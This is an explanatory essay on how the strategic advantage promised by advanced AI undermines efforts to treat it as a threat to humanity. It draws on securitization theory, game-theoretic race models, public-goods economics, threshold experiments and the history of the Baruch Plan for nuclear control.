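# AI as both an existential threat and a strategic prize: how the promise of power affects its framing as a danger to humanity

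## The argument and the concepts behind it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) appears in public debate both as a danger to human survival and as a source of wealth and military power. Some scholars and campaigners focus on the danger and want states to respond together, as they would to an asteroid heading for Earth. States have mostly not done so. One explanation is that advanced AI, unlike an asteroid, is something many states want.

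The *hazard* is the harm to humanity that a technology or natural event could cause. The *prize* is the economic, military or political advantage that a state expects to gain from possessing or using the source of that hazard. An asteroid poses a hazard but offers hardly any prize, whereas an AI system that could outdo people at research, commerce and warfare would offer a very large one. A state that expected a rival to build such a system first would have reason to hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how this could start a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. It warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in the resulting arms race.

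Persuasion matters as well as incentives. Before a government takes drastic action against a danger, somebody has to convince it that such action is needed. When a technology promises power, other people can use that promise to convince the same government of something quite different. Scholars of international relations have a theory of this kind of persuasion, called securitization.

### Securitization

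Securitizing an issue means presenting it to an audience as a threat to survival, so that the audience accepts measures beyond normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out this theory, known as the Copenhagen School approach, in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) divides the process into five components, which an imaginary asteroid can illustrate.

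Suppose a space agency finds an asteroid that will strike Earth in four years. The agency is the *securitizing actor*, the party that frames the issue as a threat. The *referent object* is humanity, the thing in need of protection, and the *existential threat* to it is the asteroid. The agency's *audience* is the governments and voters whose agreement it needs. It asks them for *extraordinary measures*, perhaps a deflection mission that skips the usual budget rounds and safety reviews. This appeal is a *securitizing move*, and it becomes securitization if the audience agrees.

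The theory treats the words themselves as a kind of action. E-International Relations, an educational site, cites the 1998 book's comparison with placing a bet or naming a ship, which people do by saying the words. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that governments can also securitize an issue without a speech, by treating it as a threat in practice.

A securitization can succeed whether or not the threat is real, because success depends on an audience finding the claim persuasive. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that governments can use such claims to justify authoritarian measures. Speakers also choose the referent object, meaning what they want to protect. Two speakers who agree on most of the facts about a technology can still ask for opposite measures because one wants to protect the nation and the other wants to protect humanity.

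### Above the level of the single state

In its early form, the theory dealt mostly with states. Buzan and Wæver (2009) recall two reasons for this in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*. States and similar organized groups find it easy to cast each other as threats. And a speaker who wants to protect something smaller or larger than a state, such as the individual or the international system, has trouble finding an audience. This is especially hard for anyone who speaks for humanity, because humanity has no equivalent of the parliament that a defence minister can ask for money and powers.

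Buzan and Wæver nevertheless thought the theory had underestimated securitization above the level of the state. They introduced the term *macrosecuritization* for cases in which one large threat organizes many smaller securitizations, as in the Cold War. Each bloc claimed to defend a way of life that was good for everyone, and people saw local conflicts on several continents as part of that contest. In such cases, the referent object is a civilization or an ideology, and much of humanity is on the enemy's side. Writers on threats to human survival mostly use the term for cases in which humanity itself is the referent object, and it has that meaning in the argument about AI. In *national securitization*, by contrast, the referent object is the nation, and the threat is usually a rival state.

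Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argues that treating a danger as a risk, or *riskification*, is a different kind of speech act from treating it as a threat. A threat causes harm directly and calls for defence, whereas a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible and calls for long-term precaution, so riskification requires neither an enemy nor an emergency.

### Sears's theory of failure

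Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why states so often fail to protect humanity as a whole. He defended his doctoral dissertation on the question at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), and died the following March, before he could turn it into a book.

The argument builds on two earlier articles by Sears. In *Existential Security* (2020), he examined human-made threats that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. He proposed that security policy take humankind as its referent object, and warned that the national security frame could make such threats worse. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021), he described how states still rely on military force and the balance of power for protection, even though human-made threats to the species have made each people's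 survival depend on the survival of all.

The dissertation's central term is *macrosecuritization failure*. Sears defines this as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states respond too weakly to reduce the danger sufficiently.

The definition of macrosecuritization failure includes the weak response, so applying the term to a case does not by itself explain why the response was weak. The term also has no obvious place for a danger that states reduce through ordinary regulation, or through riskification, without anyone treating it as a matter of survival.

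Sears surveyed ten issues. The great powers came to see four of them, at least in part, as threats to humanity that demanded unusual action: the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, and nuclear winter (the severe cooling that smoke from a nuclear war could cause). They did not reach that view on the other six: international control of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency, and the loss of biodiversity.

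Ten issues is a small sample, and the issues aren't all independent. Four concern nuclear weapons or atomic energy and two concern the climate, so they share actors and history. Some of the verdicts are also open to dispute. Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, asks in the tribute *Nathan Sears* whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated on it. Belfield also suggests counting the superpowers' agreement to limit anti-ballistic missiles as a success.

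The outcomes on the nuclear issues are hard to explain by the prize alone, because they differed even though the weapon was the same each time. One possible reply is that the great powers agreed to measures that required them to give up little. A rule against new nuclear states let the existing ones keep their weapons, which prohibition would have taken away.

For closer study Sears chose three cases: the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, which ended in the deadlock over the Baruch Plan; the making of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972; and AI from 2014 onward. In each he traced a contest between two narratives, which differ in almost every component of securitization. Applied to AI, they look roughly like this:

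| Component | Humanity narrative | National narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | Humanity | The nation |
| Threat | AI that people cannot control | A rival state that gets advanced AI first |
| Main audience | The great powers together | The state's own leaders, legislature and public |
| Measures | Mutual restraint, such as a moratorium or a joint international project | Faster development, secrecy, denying technology to the rival |

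In Sears's account, the great powers decide which narrative prevails because no world authority can speak and act for humanity. If they come to share the humanity narrative, they can agree on extraordinary measures, but if the national narrative prevails, they put their own power first and, in his words, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Sears attributes the outcome to three variables: how stable the distribution of power among states is, how much power domestic actors have over the state audience and where their interests lie, and what political leaders believe about the threats they face.

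The prize is not one of the three, though it could work through any of them. For instance, it could give an arms manufacturer an interest in the national narrative or make a leader fear that the distribution of power is about to shift. But Sears built his theory around rivalry, which can exist without anything in particular to win.

### Great powers as the states that could destroy humanity

Sears came closer to the idea of a prize in a separate 2021 paper, where he examined which states have the material capacity to destroy humanity. He proposed that a state is a great power if its national capabilities amount to an existential threat to humanity, whereas scholars have usually identified great powers by their armies, their economies or their standing among other states. He measured eight leading states (China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States)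 against three such threats: nuclear war, climate change and AI. China, Russia and the United States qualified as great powers.

This definition makes the capacity to destroy humanity a measure of power, so a state that gave it up would, on Sears's terms, stop being a great power, whatever else it kept. Together with the dissertation, this leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that the only governments able to act for humanity are those with the most to give up.

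A definition can't show that leaders think this way, however, and the three yardsticks are not equally good evidence that they do. Governments have sought nuclear weapons for their power to destroy, whereas people burn coal for cheap energy, and the capacity to harm the climate is a by-product. The same measure therefore covers states that want the dangerous capability for its own sake and states that want something else that happens to produce it. These are different kinds of prize, and a state can more easily do without the danger if it never wanted it.

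### The argument in four premises

The explanation that began with the asteroid can now be put more exactly.

1. The source of the hazard also yields an advantage.
2. The advantage goes to the state that holds the source, while the harm would fall on everyone.
3. Leaders therefore have a rival description of the same object: it is a national asset, and the danger is that another state will get it first.
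4. The national description tends to win, and states do not take the measures that would protect humanity.

Sears makes much of this argument himself. His dissertation centers on the contest between the two descriptions and on the finding that national securitization leads great powers to neglect the survival of humanity. His paper on the great powers links the capacity for mass destruction to power, and his 2021 article argues that the harm would be shared.

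Others have drawn the inference marked by "therefore" in the third premise. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells trace the framing of AI as a national security issue in the United States to its dual-use nature, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and to its power to disrupt many sectors. In their account, the prize helps cause the national narrative, a causal role that Sears gives to rivalry. Commentators on AI policy have since used Sears's work to argue that talk of a race for superintelligence repeats the pattern behind earlier failures.

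The main dispute is over how much the prize adds to the explanation. Buzan and Wæver observe that states easily cast each other as threats, which suggests that national narratives would do well even without a prize. The prize therefore adds something only if it explains what rivalry cannot, such as why the same rivals restrain themselves over one technology and compete over another. Causation may also run the other way. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht questions the assumption that AI's strategic importance must bring national security agencies into a leading role, and his title indicates the worry that people who plan for that outcome may help produce it. Some critics go further and argue that talking about prizes creates them.

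The second premise also needs qualifying. If the harm would fall on everyone, it would fall on the holder too, and a government that believed this would have a purely national reason to hold back. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that the security of humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security, since a nuclear catastrophe would destroy the state along with everything else. The two narratives therefore need not conflict. Beyond a selfish state, the argument requires a leader who thinks the prize is likely and the harm doubtful, or who expects a rival to go ahead anyway.

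The humanity narrative can also serve self-interest. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears's article of the same name, ask who gets to define humanity and who decides how to secure it. They fear that a powerful group could pursue its own interests in humanity's name, and they doubt that a language developed around the sovereign state and its enemies can be applied at the planetary level without carrying over the same habits of thought. This worry is greater when the technology is also a strategic prize. A state that already holds a dangerous technology has a strong reason to describe its spread to others as a threat to all humanity, and may even be right. A government's appeals to humanity are therefore weak evidence that it has put the prize aside, and what it offers to give up is better evidence.

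### Four properties of a prize

Prizes differ, and the argument predicts different behaviour depending on what kind of prize a hazard carries. Four properties matter in every case.

The first is size, meaning the advantage that leaders expect compared with what they would lose by forgoing it. Their expectations can be very wrong. A modest convenience lends little support to the national description, but a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals, lends it a great deal, because coming second then looks like a threat to survival in its own right.

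Prizes also differ in how exclusive they are. A cure for a disease is just as useful to a country after its neighbour has it, but military superiority disappears once a rival catches up. If states can share a benefit, a treaty can offer each of them a portion in return for restraint. This doesn't work when the benefit is being ahead, because joint control would require the leader to give up its lead.

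Timing matters because governments respond to present pressures. If the prize arrives years before the harm, the leaders who gain it won't face the consequences, and those warning of the danger must persuade people who already enjoy the benefits. An early prize also leaves time for *lock-in*, in which institutions and interests form around a technology and make it hard to give up. If some of the harm comes first, the people giving the warning can point to damage instead of forecasts.

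Finally, it may or may not be possible to have the prize without the hazard. If a safe substitute delivers the same benefit at a tolerable price, a state can drop the dangerous source and lose little, however large the benefit is. If the same feature makes the thing both valuable and dangerous, any reduction in the hazard also reduces the prize. Whether the two can be separated can change as engineers find substitutes, and it can depend on what a government wants. A government that wants electricity has alternatives to coal, while one that wants to be able to destroy its enemy's cities has fewer alternatives to nuclear weapons.

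## How a prize changes a state's choice

Whether a prize leads states into danger depends on how large the prize is, how much danger leaders see, and what each government expects its rival to do. A small game between two states, using invented numbers, shows how these factors combine.

### A game with two states

Two states can each build a dangerous technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10, since the prize is an advantage over that rival. If both build, each is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10, so the expected prize is 0. Building also brings a chance of catastrophe, in which each state loses 100 no matter who caused it. A 5% chance of catastrophe is an expected loss of 5 for each state.

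Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if one state builds and 8% if both do. A state that builds alone can expect 10 − 5 = 5, and its rival can expect −10 − 5 = −15. If both build, each can expect 0 − 8 = −8. Building is the better choice whatever the rival does, because it brings 5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back and −8 instead of −15 if the rival builds. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states build and expect −8, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built.

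If the technology is equally dangerous but offers no prize, neither state has a reason to build it. Each expects −5 if only one builds and −8 if both do, so holding back is always better. The table compares these two cases with two others in which the prize is back and the danger is greater.

| Setting | Chance of catastrophe if one builds / both build | Build alone | Hold back while the rival builds | Both build | Best choice |
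|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize, low danger | 5% / 8% | 10 − 5 = 5 | −10 − 5 = −15 | −8 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| No prize, low danger | 5% / 8% | −5 | −5 | −8 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |
| Prize, higher danger | 15% / 20% | 10 − 15 = −5 | −10 − 15 = −25 | −20 | Do what the rival does |
| Prize, highest danger | 15% / 30% | 10 − 15 = −5 | −10 − 15 = −25 | −30 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

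If the danger is 15% with one builder and 20% with two, a state no longer benefits from building first, because the expected harm of 15 exceeds the gain of 10. But if it expects its rival to build, it does better by building too, at −20 instead of −25. Each state will therefore build unless it trusts the other to hold back. This is a coordination game, which has more than one stable outcome, and the outcome in which both build is much worse for everybody than the one in which neither does. If a second builder raises the danger to 30% instead, a state has no reason to build even if it distrusts its rival, because joining in would add 15 to the expected harm to avoid a loss of 10.

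The hope of gaining 10 from the prize tempts a state to build first if a lone builder's chance of causing a catastrophe is below 10%. Once its rival is building, the fear of losing 10 makes a state build too if a second builder adds less than 10 percentage points to that chance. Fear can therefore keep both states building a technology that neither would have wanted to build first.

A larger prize can also cancel the effect of a greater danger. If the prize in the bottom row were 20, a state that built alone would expect 5 and its rival −35. If both built, each would expect −30. The states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma, with a far worse outcome than before.

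States decide whether to build based on how dangerous they believe AI is, but their expected losses depend on the actual danger. Suppose the bottom row is correct. If both governments believe the top row instead, both will build, and each will face an expected loss of 30. If only one believes it, that government will build alone, and the other will hold back but still face an expected loss of 25. A warning keeps both at 0 only if it persuades both.

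### How much safety a race costs

In this game a state either builds or holds back, but a real project can also be more or less careful. Several researchers have modelled how much care competitors take in a *race*, a competition in which each side speeds up or accepts more danger because it fears the other will get the prize first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e =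 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to zero, while keeping full enmity and raising the number of teams to five increases it to 80%.

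In this model, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the risk. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if capabilities are unknown, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each team knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, and so do two teams that know they are close in capability. When enmity is lower, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

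These results depend on the strong assumptions that no team can stay out of the race, the highest score always wins, and only the winner's precautions matter. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps much of this structure for a race between two states but adds luck. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 52% chance when decisiveness is 1 and a 73% chance when it is 10.

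More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners on safety is more likely to bring victory. The effect of public knowledge also depends on decisiveness. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. In one set of calculations, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that the danger grows if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

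Four historical cases, including the space race and South Africa's secret nuclear programme, illustrate the theory but do not test it, because one was picked for each combination of public or private knowledge and a large or small gap. The model also assumes that each state enters the race, although most states have never tried to build nuclear weapons.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to make, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait until it understands more. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Since e is always below 1, losing is never as bad as a disaster.

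One result is that safer technology can increase the overall danger. In an example with fairly low enmity and one state ahead, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, both wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the overall danger.

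The effect of a close race depends on how hostile the states are. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners to win, and the danger falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology until it catches up, and the danger then rises. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, summarizes the model as a warning about closely matched competitors, which covers only half of this result. Stafford and colleagues also make two optimistic choices. They assume that a state that has fully mastered the technology can no longer cause a disaster, and where several equilibria exist, they report the least dangerous one.

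In all three models, more enmity either increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. This bears on the dispute over whether the prize adds anything to rivalry, because "enmity" here includes both. As Emery-Xu and colleagues explain, losing can be harmful because the winner is an enemy or because the technology brings a large gain in power. They expect even bitter rivals to take few risks over a new fighter jet, since coming second would do them little harm. They also presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. On this view, a dangerous race needs both a rival and a prize. That is plausible, but it comes from how they interpret the enmity parameter, and we can't tell from the models how much each part contributes in a real case.

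A state might also give up one prize in exchange for another. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is of certain sizes.

### Dangers that one state can remove alone

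States can fail to deal with a danger for reasons unrelated to a prize. Protection from a danger that threatens everyone is what economists call a global public good. Every country benefits from it, even those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classifies such goods by the kind of effort they require.

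Some global public goods need only a *single best effort*, meaning that one country or coalition can provide them for everybody. Barrett's example in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* is deflecting an asteroid, which he is confident a single country would pay for if it had to. According to his chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), somebody will probably carry out such a project if the country with the most to gain would gain more than the whole project costs. If only the combined gain of all countries exceeds the cost, they have to agree on how to share the cost.

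Other goods depend on the *weakest link*. The eradication of smallpox required every country's cooperation, and Barrett notes that the last case of endemic smallpox, in Somalia in 1977, could have kept the disease alive if nobody had isolated the patient and vaccinated the people around him. Limiting climate change takes an *aggregate effort*, because the total of all emissions determines the outcome, and each country can hope that others will make the cuts. Finally, some goods require *mutual restraint*, where countries have to refrain from doing something, such as using or spreading nuclear weapons. (Barrett has a separate category for common standards, which countries follow willingly once enough others do.)

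This classification complicates the comparison between asteroids and AI. An asteroid offers hardly any prize, but it also differs from AI in that one capable state could remove the danger without anybody's permission. No state can make AI safe for everyone merely by declining to build it. Because the cases differ in both ways, a better response to asteroids wouldn't prove that the lack of a prize was the cause. Still, the prize itself often creates the need for restraint. In the game without a prize, both states held back without an agreement because neither had a reason to build.

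A technology can also fall into more than one category. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied Barrett's scheme to highly advanced AI developed by governments. It classed the technical problem of making AI safe as a single best effort, since one country could solve it for every country. But preventing any country from seizing the benefits for itself would take mutual restraint, and a race could leave too little time for the technical work on safety.

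### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Cooperation may also fail because states don't know how much is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with a game that simplified a climate negotiation. In groups of ten, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played for real money, without being told that the game represented climate negotiations.

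Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and kept any money they didn't spend. Each chip a student bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. But if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a much larger sum. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. The researchers ran four versions with ten groups each.

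| Version | Threshold in chips | Loss for each student | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of loss uncertain | 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be had no significant effect on cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold that would trigger it made cooperation collapse. When the students knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but most bought fewer than they had pledged when they didn't know it, although their average pledge was slightly higher.

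Uncertainty about the threshold for avoiding catastrophe turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 and nine students buy 15 chips each, the tenth can save everyone, including himself, by spending €6 to avoid a loss of €15. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 including the ordinary payment of €0.05, so it doesn't benefit him to buy a chip for €1, even though the group's ten members would gain €2 between them.

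The same reasoning implies that a small amount of uncertainty should do little harm. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated that cooperation should fail once the range of possible thresholds was wider than about 16 chips. They tested five ranges with a total of 500 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided catastrophe. Their figures for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, which suggests that they reused the data from those games and that the new evidence comes from the three ranges in between.

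According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, later experiments have confirmed the collapse but also shown that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. A vague warning may therefore be better than no warning.

Students playing once for a few euros are a poor substitute for governments, which can bargain for years and punish those who break their word. But the experiment weakens any claim that failure requires a prize. The temptation to save a little money was enough, though no student stood to gain power over another. Nobody knows where a threshold for catastrophe might lie in AI development either, so that uncertainty, as well as the prize, could cause a poor response to warnings about AI.

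### Who gains, and who believes in the prize

All of these models treat a state as a single person with one set of gains and losses. But an arms company or a branch of the military can profit from a weapons project that leaves the country worse off. Such interests are one of Sears's three variables, but the small game leaves them out. Hatz's review lists domestic political manoeuvring among the reasons the Baruch Plan failed, along with Cold War tensions, secrecy and concerns about sovereignty.

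Emery-Xu and colleagues consider one domestic difference by assuming that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster. In their model, a democracy racing an autocracy takes less care than it would against another democracy, because it responds to its rival's weaker precautions. However, this assumption reduces a country's politics to a single number. They also acknowledge that states may race for prestige. Between 1964 and 1966, the United States spent over 4% of its federal budget on its space agency, NASA, partly for prestige.

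In the models, states also know from the start what winning is worth. In reality, somebody has to persuade leaders that a prize exists and that a rival is close to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can increase the danger, because leaders who think a small lead will decide the outcome are more willing to give up safety.

Their account of the missile race of the 1950s shows how such a belief can form. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 and that it had 40 itself, yet by 1965 it had produced over 1,000. The mistaken estimate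 can explain why the build-up began, but most of the missiles were built after the United States had learned the real Soviet number.

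## Nuclear weapons

The missile race of the 1950s continued an arms race that some scientists had predicted before anyone exploded an atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, because he thought only early openness could prevent an arms race. That September the two leaders signed a memorandum rejecting the idea and asking for steps to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, warned that the race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb.

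In April 1945, less than two weeks after Harry Truman became president, Secretary of War Henry Stimson gave him a similar warning, that the weapon might lead to the complete destruction of modern civilization. In September, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stimson proposed approaching Moscow directly. He thought the Soviets would grow more suspicious if the Americans negotiated with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". Navy Secretary James Forrestal disagreed, and argued to the cabinet that the bomb and the knowledge behind it were the property of the American people.

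Truman seemed at first to side with Stimson. In October he told Congress that the hope of civilization lay in international arrangements to renounce the bomb, if possible. The Soviet government agreed in December to a United Nations commission on the subject, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution.

### The plan for an international authority

Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson's committee enlisted five consultants to help prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led them, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. They finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March 1946. It started from the premise that the same machinery produced both the hazard and part of the prize. Making atomic energy for peace and making it for bombs were, they wrote, "in much of their course interchangeable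 and interdependent". A country with its own uranium mines and reactors would already have done much of the work of building a weapon.

The consultants didn't believe inspectors could solve this by watching plants that rival governments owned. They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium in quantity. States could still do safer work under licence, such as producing isotopes for medicine. The Authority's monopoly would make cheating easier to spot, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, other countries would have plants too. The government that seized them would still need perhaps a year to make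 bombs.

The plan offered warning but did not settle how anyone would respond to it. It also let the United States keep its bombs during a transition whose stages the two sides would have to negotiate.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch appealed to the UN commission on behalf of humanity, telling its members that they were there "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted by Lewis-Jones). But he had changed the plan to make punishment for violators certain and to require the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their power to veto it. Acheson thought the demand to give up the veto was pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the terms of a treaty, and he expected the Soviets to take it as a threat.

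Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months. Negotiators would work out the details of control separately.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | An international authority runs them | An international authority runs them | States keep them |
| Existing US bombs | The US gives them up at a stage still to be agreed | The US gives them up once controls work | The US destroys them within three months |
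| Violations | Early warning, with no fixed penalty | Punishment that no state can veto | Each state punishes offenders at home, and the veto stays |

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's terms would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. The United States, under Gromyko's terms, would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building.

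On 30 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union blocked it in June 1948. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the Nagasaki design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed to Moscow.

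### How the two governments weighed danger against advantage

Truman's private papers show that he took the danger seriously and still wanted to keep the bomb. In July 1945 he wondered in his diary whether the bomb was the "fire destruction" prophesied in the Bible. A year later, during the UN talks, he wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. That month the US Navy and Army exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll, out of a stockpile of roughly ten.

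In June 1947, the board that evaluated those tests for the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the bomb in both ways in a single document. Its members called the uncontrolled use of atomic weapons a threat to mankind and thought an attack could depopulate vast areas of the Earth. They also concluded that, without absolute guarantees of peace, the United States had no alternative but to keep making them. Since they believed their own warning, disbelief can't fully explain their recommendation.

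Soviet records suggest almost entirely that Stalin saw the bomb as a source of national power rather than a danger to humanity. He set up a special committee to build one two weeks after Hiroshima. According to a second-hand account, he told his officials that the balance had been destroyed and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. On 25 January 1946, the day after the UN created its Atomic Energy Commission, he met Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, whose notes record an instruction to work broadly, "on a Russian scale". In public Stalin played the weapon down, as he had every reason to do while only the United States had it. He said in September 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but not decide a war. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a 2026 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, similarly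 concludes that Truman was half persuaded of the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

Rivalry alone could have defeated the plan. Stalin's police state would have had to admit foreign inspectors, and neither Washington nor Moscow trusted the other's promises. But the advantage and status of having the weapon evidently mattered between close allies as well. The United States and Britain had built the bomb together, yet in August 1946 Truman signed a law that ended the sharing of atomic secrets with Britain. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. They feared the Soviet Union, but Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin also resented how his American counterpart talked to him, and an official who was present remembered him asking for a bomb with a Union Jack on it.

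After the Soviet test, the United States faced the choice again with a far more powerful weapon. In October 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, whose unlimited power they called "a danger to humanity as a whole". Truman approved its development in January 1950. According to a State Department official's later account, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he replied that this left him no choice.

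### From a means of winning to a means of staying safe

The bomb lacked nearly all the properties that make a prize easier to give up. The prize was large, because one aircraft could destroy a city, and American planners hoped that the bomb would offset the much bigger Soviet army in Europe. But it didn't yet give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. With about ten bombs in 1946, the United States could not have disarmed or occupied the Soviet Union, and it didn't get its way at the UN.

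Sharing the monopoly would also have ended it, so nobody could offer the Soviet Union a share. The United States gained its prize, the bomb and the end of the war with Japan, in 1945, years before any country could threaten humanity as a whole. Hiroshima had shown what one bomb could do to a city, but those who warned of a threat to the species were still making a forecast.

Engineers could partly separate reactors from bombs, as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants tried to do, but could not separate the bomb's military value from its danger.

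Governments then changed their view of what the weapon was for. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces, which had so far existed mainly to win wars, would now have to avert them. According to this idea, known as deterrence, a rational enemy won't attack a country that can still retaliate after a surprise attack, because doing so would be suicidal. Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* describes an earlier phase of the debate, from 1945 to about 1960, when the leading ideas called for some form of world political order to replace competition between armed states. People expected a nuclear war soon if nothing changed. Deterrence displaced these ideas in the middle and later Cold War.

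Oddly, calls to remake world politics were loudest before hydrogen bombs existed, when there were few atomic bombs and scientists didn't yet know what a nuclear war would do to the climate. As the weapons became capable of the destruction the early warnings had described, deterrence gave governments a reason to keep them.

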